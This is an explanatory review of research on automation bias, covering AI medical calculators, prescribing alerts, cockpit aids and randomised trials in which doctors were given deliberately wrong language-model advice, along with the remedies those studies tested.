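AI systems that calculate medical scores also have to gather facts from patient notes before doing the arithmetic. Researchers know the correct value of every input, so they can measure the errors at each step precisely. These measurements show which errors remain once a reliable tool takes over the arithmetic, but they can't show whether people become careless, because the errors are made by machines.

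Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, divided the work between two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for 55 medical calculators and wrote a small program for each. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, picked out the values from each patient's note, and the program calculated the answer. This system answered 86.7% of 1,100 test cases correctly, compared with 69.5% when the small model had to produce the final answer without the programs. The programs therefore cut the number of wrong answers from about 336 to 146.

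Of those 146 errors, 80 involved a wrong input. In one case, the model did not infer that a patient taking a cholesterol-lowering drug had high cholesterol, so the risk score came out one point too low. In the other 66, the inputs were right and the error was in the program or in how it rounded or presented the answer. One program looked for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word and converted the wrong steroid, giving a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. A person converting the dose by hand would be unlikely to make that mistake, so it is a new kind of error, like those caused by drop-down menus in ordering software.

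Wrong inputs account for 55% of the remaining errors. Zhong and colleagues sorted errors by step only for the system with the programs, so their figures can't show whether the small model became worse at reading notes. They also classed every case with a wrong input as an input error, even if the program would have failed as well.

Which step causes the most trouble also depends on how much of the task the system has to work out for itself. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-Pro*, tested AI systems on 2,268 cases of three kinds. In some, the question named the calculator. In others, it described only a clinical goal, such as judging a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding, and the system had to choose several calculators. In a small third set, one calculator needed the result of another. The errors of their own system fell out as follows:

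| Task | Errors in choosing calculators | Errors in the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One calculator, named in the question | 7 | 929 |
| Several calculators, not named | 883 | 237 |
| Calculators that depend on each other | 12 | 50 |

These counts are rough. Zhao and colleagues write that they examined 50 cases by hand, but the counts add up to more than 2,000, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Even so, the difference between the first two rows is too large to be explained by how the errors were classified. A study that tells people which calculator to use will find mostly input errors and will miss the mistakes doctors make when they have to choose one themselves.

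The system's scores were right less often for calculators that need more inputs. They were right 69% of the time for calculators with up to three inputs, 54% for those with four to seven, and 43% for those with more than seven.

Before calculating, the system checked the inputs for missing values, impossible categories and wrong units, and compared each value with the patient's notes. When Zhao and colleagues switched these checks off, the share of correct inputs for the linked calculators fell from 88.5% to 68.8%, and the share of correct final scores fell from 75.8% to 64.5%, though this set had only 62 cases. Bokser's proposed warning about a weight that doesn't fit a child's age would apply the same kind of check to figures that people enter.

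## Laboratory experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Han and colleagues found that people left wrong answers in forms that software had filled in, but it was unclear whether they trusted the software or just found the questions hard. Experimenters can separate these explanations by setting the same task with no aid, with a correct aid and with a deliberately wrong aid. Compared with having no aid, the extra errors people make with the wrong aid are the harm it does, and the errors they avoid with the correct aid are its benefit.

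### A simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required them to press a particular button.

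Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 events, missed six and was wrong about six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an event when the aid was silent | 3% | 41% |
| Followed a wrong instruction | not applicable | 65% |
| Responded correctly to the other 88 events | 82% | 94% |
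| Responded correctly overall | 84% | 89% |

The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided group did better over all 100 events. For events on which the aid was silent, pressing any button counted as noticing the event, whereas the other events required the right button. This difference in scoring may be why the unaided group did so much better on those events than on the rest.

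The aid announced events correctly 94% of the time, but the students put the figure at 81% on average. They still missed many of its failures, perhaps because they were taking part for course credit and errors had no consequences, so they saw little reason to check. Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, as expected from Lijo's model, and those who said it let them hand over responsibility tended to make more.

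In a related simulator study of professional pilots, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the cockpit computer falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

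### Missing and false drug alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by Lyell and colleagues (2017), used all three versions of the task. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe lists of drugs for nine invented patients. Each list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out.

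For three of the patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it warned about the dangerous drug. For the last three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told the students to trust the reference if it conflicted with the alerts.

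| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs without any alerts, so the software's failure to alert them accounts for only about 29 of the 77.8 percentage points. False alerts account for about 57 of the 64.3. A wrong instruction also did more harm than no instruction in the cockpit experiment.

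Some students trusted the software too little. In 8.3% of the cases with correct alerts, they overrode the warning and prescribed the dangerous drug, often because the patient already took it regularly.

### How often the alerts could fail

These rates make it possible to calculate how unreliable the alerts could be before students missed more dangerous drugs with them than without them. Let *f* be the share of dangerous drugs that the software fails to flag. The two are equal when

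8.3 × (1 − *f*) + 77.8 × *f* = 49.1

which gives *f* = 40.8 / 69.5, or about 59%. Alerts that failed less often than this would still reduce omission errors. If they failed for 10% of dangerous drugs, students would miss about 15% of those drugs instead of 49%.

The calculation assumes that students respond the same way no matter how often the alerts fail. This is reasonable near the break-even point, because the software in the experiment was wrong for half of the patients for whom it gave alerts. The assumption is less safe at a 10% failure rate, because people may check a more reliable system less. But even if students missed every dangerous drug that such a system failed to flag, they would miss only 17.5% of dangerous drugs overall.

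Counting false alerts makes the software look worse. In the experiment, each missing alert came with a false one. If leaving out a safe drug is as harmful as giving a dangerous one, the software does more harm than good once it fails for about a third of patients. A similar calculation for the cockpit aid gives a limit of about 20% of events, and the aid actually failed on 12%.

### Looking without seeing

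*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses the prescribing software's logs of when students opened the drug reference. When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it if there were no alerts, 27% if the alerts were wrong and 18% if the alerts were correct. They were also less likely to open the page on the dangerous drug when alerts were on but none appeared for that drug than when they knew the alerts were off.

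Failing to check the page explains only some of the errors. With the silent software, 46% of students missed the dangerous drug even though they opened the page that would have revealed the problem. Without alerts, 35% did the same, so much of this failure was unrelated to automation. The students may have skimmed the page or not understood how it applied to the patient.

False alerts are better evidence of bias rather than sensible effort-saving. Even after opening a page that contradicted the alert, 45.9% of students left out the safe drug. Some may still have thought leaving out a drug was the cautious choice, especially as no real patient would go without it.

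### Frequency and causes across many studies

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis (Goddard, 2012), describes a review by Goddard and colleagues of how common automation bias is across different fields. The search began with 13,821 papers and ended with 74 relevant studies, including 30 from healthcare and 26 from aviation. Only four, all from healthcare, were good enough and similar enough to combine. In these, people with wrong computer advice made the wrong decision in 54% of cases, compared with 42% without it. The estimated relative increase in risk was 26%, with a plausible range of 11% to 44%.

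This average is not a general rate of automation bias. Three of the four studies were about reading heart traces, which people often got wrong without any advice. The fourth compared nurses checking computer-generated orders with nurses checking handwritten ones, which is not quite the same as giving them wrong advice.

Other experiments record people's answers before and after they consult the software. Goddard considers this the clearest measure because it doesn't count people who were already wrong as misled. In four such studies, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, clinicians went from 29% correct to 50% correct after using an information system, although they abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases, or about a quarter of those they originally had right. These studies had no control group, so some people might have changed their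 minds without the software.

Goddard found that people rely more on an aid when they trust it and when they doubt their own judgement. Inexperienced people seem more prone to automation bias, but they also gain the most from good advice. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not eliminate it. When the simulated AI system made a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

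Researchers disagree about whether people must be busy with something else for these problems to arise. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* ties complacency to competing tasks, and the students in the cockpit experiment also had a joystick to attend to. But a second systematic review, which Lyell and colleagues summarise, found automation bias in some single tasks and not in others. It suggested that the bias depends on how complicated it is to verify the aid's output.

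The prescribing experiment supports part of this second view, because automation bias appeared even though the students had only one task. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no clear difference. In a separate analysis, students who missed errors reported lower mental load than those who caught them. This is evidence against overload as the cause, though the work may have felt easy because they skipped checking.

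The experiment can't settle whether difficult checks increase automation bias, because its long cases were apparently no harder than its short ones. Lyell and colleagues wrote the long cases with eight drugs instead of three and more facts in the patient's history, but without alerts the students missed about as many errors in the long cases (48%) as in the short ones (46%). Both views could also be right, since checking takes more away from other work when there is a competing task, and a complicated answer takes longer to check. In Lijo's model, either is a reason to check less.

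### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even without automation, people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people got used to answering that there was none and stopped searching sooner.

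The detection rate fell from 93% to 70% as the tools became rare, but the number of missed tools also fell, from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 displays. If reviewers of drafts behaved the same way, reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% would lead them to catch a smaller share of the errors, but far fewer errors would remain in the finished work. Better drafts would leave more errors only if detection fell much more steeply than it did in this experiment.

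Studies of automated aids have similar findings. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more prone to automation bias when an aid is highly accurate, and Goddard lists experiments in which people monitored a less reliable aid more closely. In some of these experiments, varying the aid's reliability also kept people more alert. But making an aid worse on purpose would rarely be sensible, because people would also lose correct advice.

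Errors are far more common in most laboratory tasks than in real work. Every patient in the prescribing experiment, for example, had a dangerous drug on the list. Experiments may therefore overestimate how many errors people catch in practice. They may also underestimate this number, because participants are often students and nobody gets hurt if they are careless. Later trials have tested practising doctors with language models, but on written cases. Lyell and colleagues warn that their rates do not indicate how common automation bias is in clinics.

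Real errors are rare, which also changes the balance between missing and false alerts. Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous, and respond to alerts as the students did. Without alerts, they would miss about ten of the dangerous orders. With software that flags 18 of the 20, they would miss about three. But if the software also falsely flags 50 of the 980 safe orders, doctors would withhold about 32 of the drugs in the safe orders instead of four. They would avoid seven dangerous prescriptions, but 28 more patients would go without a drug they needed.

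Doctors who see many false alerts probably won't follow 64% of them. They learn to override alerts, as staff at UCSF had, and may then dismiss the correct ones too. An experiment with nine patients is too short to show that change.

### Wrong answers to film questions

Language models rarely respond with "I don't know", so people who use them may become less willing to say it too. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

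In the first two experiments, participants without AI left 36% and 44% of the questions unanswered, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could consult the model. The later experiments added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
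|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 3, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 4, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Experiment 4, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment 5, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 5, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its answers must have replaced some correct answers they knew or would have guessed, as well as "I don't know" responses. People with access were also much more confident. In the third experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

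Payment helped somewhat. In the fourth experiment, it reduced consultations of the model from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this. Even so, about 76% of the answers from paid participants with AI in that experiment were wrong and 16% were right, which works out to a loss of 36 cents each. Those without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who answered "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

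Participants didn't know the advice was wrong, so relying on it could still have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but someone whose experience with AI has mostly been good may reasonably expect a correct answer about a turtle. Unlike the prescribing students, who had a reference that could expose a bad alert, these participants had no evidence in front of them that the answer was wrong. The experiments therefore show that a wrong answer can displace people's doubts, but they are weaker evidence of automation bias in the strict sense.

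The results also don't show what happens when the advice is usually right. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. With advice from models like these, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might well give more correct answers.

### Remedies tested in the laboratory

Goddard describes two studies in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias and a third in which it did not. Participants in the third study who felt accountable did make fewer errors, but that may just be because conscientious people both feel responsible and check more.

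Skitka tested several other remedies in a second cockpit experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

None of these measures reduced omission errors. A second crew member and the "Verify" prompt did not reduce commission errors either. Only teaching people about the errors reduced those, and the students who were taught still followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those who had learned only that they could check. People who know about commission errors have a reason to compare an instruction with the gauges. Omissions are harder to guard against because no instruction prompts the comparison.

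Lyell and colleagues list practice with an aid that fails among the remedies that have had little success. Goddard found clearer evidence that training reduces complacency than that it reduces automation bias. People may learn to check more often without getting better at judging what they see.

*Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning has worked. People warned about the system's errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 seconds in the control group. But they spent only about half as long on the pages one level above. People told that they were responsible for the decision behaved more like the control group.

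Changing the display may help more than general warnings. Goddard cites studies in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when it displayed a confidence level for each piece of advice. Other studies Goddard cites suggest that a display should describe the situation instead of giving a command. Most of these findings come from single experiments.

Another idea is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used this order. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

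Answering first was not enough to protect participants from wrong advice. When they didn't learn whether their final answers were correct, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right was no more persuasive, at 38%. All participants answered first, so the experiments can't show whether answering first helped a little. The questions were also hard. Average accuracy in a preliminary test was 47%, where guessing would give 50%, so many participants had no firm answer to begin with.

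Feedback made a large difference. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the reliable model's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable model's advice 21% of the time. Reliance tended to start high and fall only after people had seen the model make mistakes. Jones and colleagues point out that such immediate feedback is often unavailable outside the laboratory. A doctor who approves a wrong dose may not hear about it for days, if at all.

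## Randomised trials of doctors given wrong AI advice

Most people in the laboratory experiments were students or members of the public. Practising doctors know more medicine and should be better at spotting wrong advice, especially if they have learned about the mistakes language models make. In 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

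### Planted errors in three of six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive optional access to error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other 22 to receive optional access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could also use ordinary medical references. About 70% of participants in both groups looked at ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

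| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The difference in reasoning scores plausibly lies between 8.3 and 19.7 points. These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well when the advice was correct, the unadjusted gap on the three cases with wrong advice was about 23 points for the reasoning score and 29 for the top diagnosis. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger still, because some never looked at it.

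Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. A copy of the trial's official record on the website Syfrah (2025) lists the points available. For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. Each plausible diagnosis and each correct answer about the findings earned a point. Participants then chose the diagnosis they thought most likely, which earned 9 points if it was reasonable and 18 if it was the most accurate one. They could earn up to 3 more points for suggesting next steps.

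If each diagnosis could earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum score was 30 points, and the top diagnosis accounted for 60% of that. The "reasoning" score therefore mostly measures whether the doctor got the diagnosis right. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the plan published in April 2025, gave the top diagnosis only 2 points. With those weights, the unadjusted gap would have been roughly 8 points instead of 11.6. The weighting affects the size of the gap, but the doctors whose AI advice contained errors also did worse on the diagnosis itself.

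A more serious limitation is that both groups had AI. The trial shows how much worse the doctors did with faulty advice than with error-free advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice. The faulty advice helped overall if the doctors would have averaged 65% on their own, but did harm if they would have averaged 80%. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared 60 AI-trained doctors with and without a language model, but did not compare right advice with wrong.

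*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that distinguished correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often made diagnoses worse, though experts were less likely to follow it.

### The same wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the result of Qazi's trial may not show a bias specific to machines. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague might do just as badly. Testing this would require giving doctors the same wrong advice and telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a colleague.

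Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had done this four years earlier with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who also read X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each doctor saw eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, and the suggestion was wrong in two of them. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions. The researchers told half the doctors that the suggestions came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained model, and the other half that they came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as having expert-level accuracy.

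The label made no significant difference to how often doctors reached the right diagnosis. But radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, and the other doctors about 38 points more often. This supports the objection, although the label could still have a small effect.

Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong, so their figures measure how often doctors detected errors. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected neither, so they detected about half overall. The other doctors detected about 38%. Gaube and colleagues call doctors who missed both errors "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify gullible individuals. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, a quarter would miss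 both by luck alone.

The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, yet they followed it just as often. Doctors' stated opinions of AI are therefore a poor guide to how much they rely on it. These opinions also vary between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, an experiment that used only correct advice, doctors rated AI advice higher than human advice. In a more recent randomised study of internal medicine faculty, covered in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), doctors rated AI and human advice equally and adopted them at nearly the same rate.

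The objection matters more for psychology than for patients. Doctors can show automation bias even if they would also trust a colleague too much. Gaube and colleagues also point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can give its answer before they start. The X-ray experiment removed this difference by showing the advice first in both groups.

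Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care doctors' accuracy held steady. But even doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

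### How doctors revise their answers

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) recorded doctors' answers before and after AI advice. They showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment, using any source except a language model. After each answer, they either read a prepared reply from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then change their answer.

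Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw a white man play the patient, and the other half saw a Black woman. After the doctors reconsidered their answers with AI, average scores rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. The researchers randomised only which patient the doctors saw, so no group reconsidered its answers without AI. Some of the doctors might have improved simply by thinking again.

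The researchers planted no errors, but a wrong answer from GPT-4 could have gone unnoticed. On the first question, only 12% of the doctors initially chose the correct option, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a low dose and a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4's advice was consistent during the study, but when the researchers repeated the question on the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test. That advice would have confirmed the mistake most of the doctors had already made, and comparing their answers before and after would have shown no change.

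The averages also don't show how often doctors gave up correct answers. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that, with AI assistance, individual doctors corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses but occasionally abandoned correct ones for the AI's mistakes.

Doctors also disregard good advice. Goh and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnoses of 50 doctors, although the model alone did better than they did. Penda's clinicians likewise often followed only part of AI Consult's good advice.

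### Improving on poor advice

Doctors with AI advice can sometimes do better than either would alone, even when the advice is usually poor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but not in some kinds of complex case.

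The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six complex written cases. Each doctor decided one case without AI and the rest with one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| | Optimal decisions | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
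| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups differed significantly from doctors without AI, so the 56.3% figure may overstate the benefit of a recommendation. But recommendations that were wrong two-thirds of the time showed no sign of doing harm.

The doctors did rely on the system to some extent, choosing the exact treatment it recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% when they could not see the advice. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. It helped that they often adjusted a poor recommendation slightly, for example by changing the amount of fluid, because treatments close to the recommended one were optimal much more often than those further away. Several doctors wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient.

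This result is compatible with the trial in Pakistan. A fluid dose can be nearly right, and a doctor who starts from it may settle on a good one. A diagnosis that researchers have deliberately made wrong is more likely to mislead a doctor. Planted errors may therefore do more damage than many of the errors a model makes on its own, although the model's own errors could also be harder to spot.

### A reminder and a traffic light

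Qazi, Ali and colleagues next tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 doctors trained in AI. The recommendations for three cases contained significant errors, this time for both groups. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's average accuracy on medical tests and, for each case, a coloured signal with a confidence score.

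Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, rated their confidence in each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the signal was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green signal came with a standard warning about AI.

Doctors who saw the reminder and the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This figure is an average over wrong and correct advice, which each made up half of the recommendations in the trial. If the signals made no difference when the advice was correct, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. They could also have made doctors doubt some correct recommendations, which would mean that the gain on wrong advice was larger but partly offset by a loss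 on correct advice. A hospital would need to know the two effects separately, because normally far more than half of the recommendations it sees will be correct.

The doctors may not have become better at checking, either. A machine also sets the light, so someone who rejects advice because the light is red is just following a different machine. That works as long as the light is reliable. It might be less reliable for natural errors than for planted ones, since language models can make the same mistake and produce the same wrong diagnosis. A green light could then make the error more convincing.

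The trial also can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the reminder. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment on sorting samples of dark and light cells, suggests that the wording of a reminder matters. On samples where the AI was wrong, people misclassified 13% if they had been told it was wrong 20% of the time, 20% if told it was 80% correct, and 29% if told neither. The warning did not affect how people responded to correct advice. The study did not specifically recruit doctors, and the task was much simpler than a diagnosis.

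### Patients who contradicted the AI

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust an unreliable model when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Doctors more often see whether a patient gets better, which is harder to interpret. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether seeing whether patients got better would reveal that an AI system was wrong.

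In two online experiments with a total of 223 doctors, each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

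| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To see that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

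The second experiment is stronger evidence that doctors failed to learn. Patients recovered equally often under both labels, and the average doctor left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, enough to see that they did as well as the others. But the AI's advice explains only the 20-point difference between the two ratings. With or without advice from a machine, people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway.

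Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been sensible for the doctors to defer to the system. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. This defence is fair for their first few decisions but weaker for the ratings they gave after 60 patients.

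The researchers did not test labels from a human expert, but they had found the same pattern among internet users in an earlier study that did not explicitly present the labels as the work of AI. That again suggests that people trust the advice more than they trust machines in particular. In the first of the new experiments, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was predicted how often they gave the drug.

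### What short written cases leave out

A written case usually contains the facts a doctor needs, selected and in order. In a consultation, the doctor has to obtain them, and a wrong AI suggestion could influence which questions the doctor asks. If the AI suggests a muscle strain, for example, the doctor may never ask about the patient's heart. The error would then have shifted to history-taking, where an experiment that supplies the history can't detect it.

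As in the laboratory experiments, errors in the advice were unrealistically common and no patient could be harmed. The doctors given wrong advice in Qazi's trials got it in half of their cases, and the doctors who read the X-rays got it in a quarter.

In practice, doctors can revise a diagnosis when test results come back or a patient returns without improving, which the written cases in the trials did not allow. Some of the errors that doctors accepted in the trials would therefore be discovered later, though perhaps after a delay that harmed the patient. Doctors at work may have less than the roughly 12 minutes per case that participants had in Pakistan, and they also deal with interruptions and other patients.

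Simulated consultations restore some of these conditions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received AI suggestions while they were still talking to the patient and forming their first ideas. The researchers still saw a sign of over-reliance, so the problem does not seem limited to written cases.

Evidence from real practice is less worrying but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. But the notes would look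 just as similar if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway. To measure how often doctors caught the chatbot's errors, the researchers would have to identify the wrong assessments and check how the doctors responded to them.

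## How clinicians check AI-drafted messages, notes and orders

Many patients can now message their doctor through a patient portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical record. More than 100 American health systems use AI to help answer these messages, usually by drafting a reply for a clinician to edit and send. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts and measured how many of them doctors caught.

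### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In the experiment, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them before "sending" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child.

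Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who has too little insulin. It needs emergency treatment, but it can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so people may mistake it for a stomach bug. The draft contained this mistake, giving general advice about stomach viruses although the child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis. Such advice can look sensible on its own. To find the error, a doctor had to go back to the original message and work out what the symptoms meant, much as they would have without a draft, and five of the 20 doctors did so.

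In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four errors. Each error got past 13 to 15 doctors, and between 35% and 45% sent the wrong drafts unchanged. For each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but did not correct the error, so doctors who edit a draft have not necessarily checked it.

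Afterwards, 95% of the doctors said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% thought they were safe to use. Doctors can hold these opinions and still miss errors, because an error they haven't noticed gives them no reason to think the drafts unsafe. Their mental workload may have fallen partly because they checked less.

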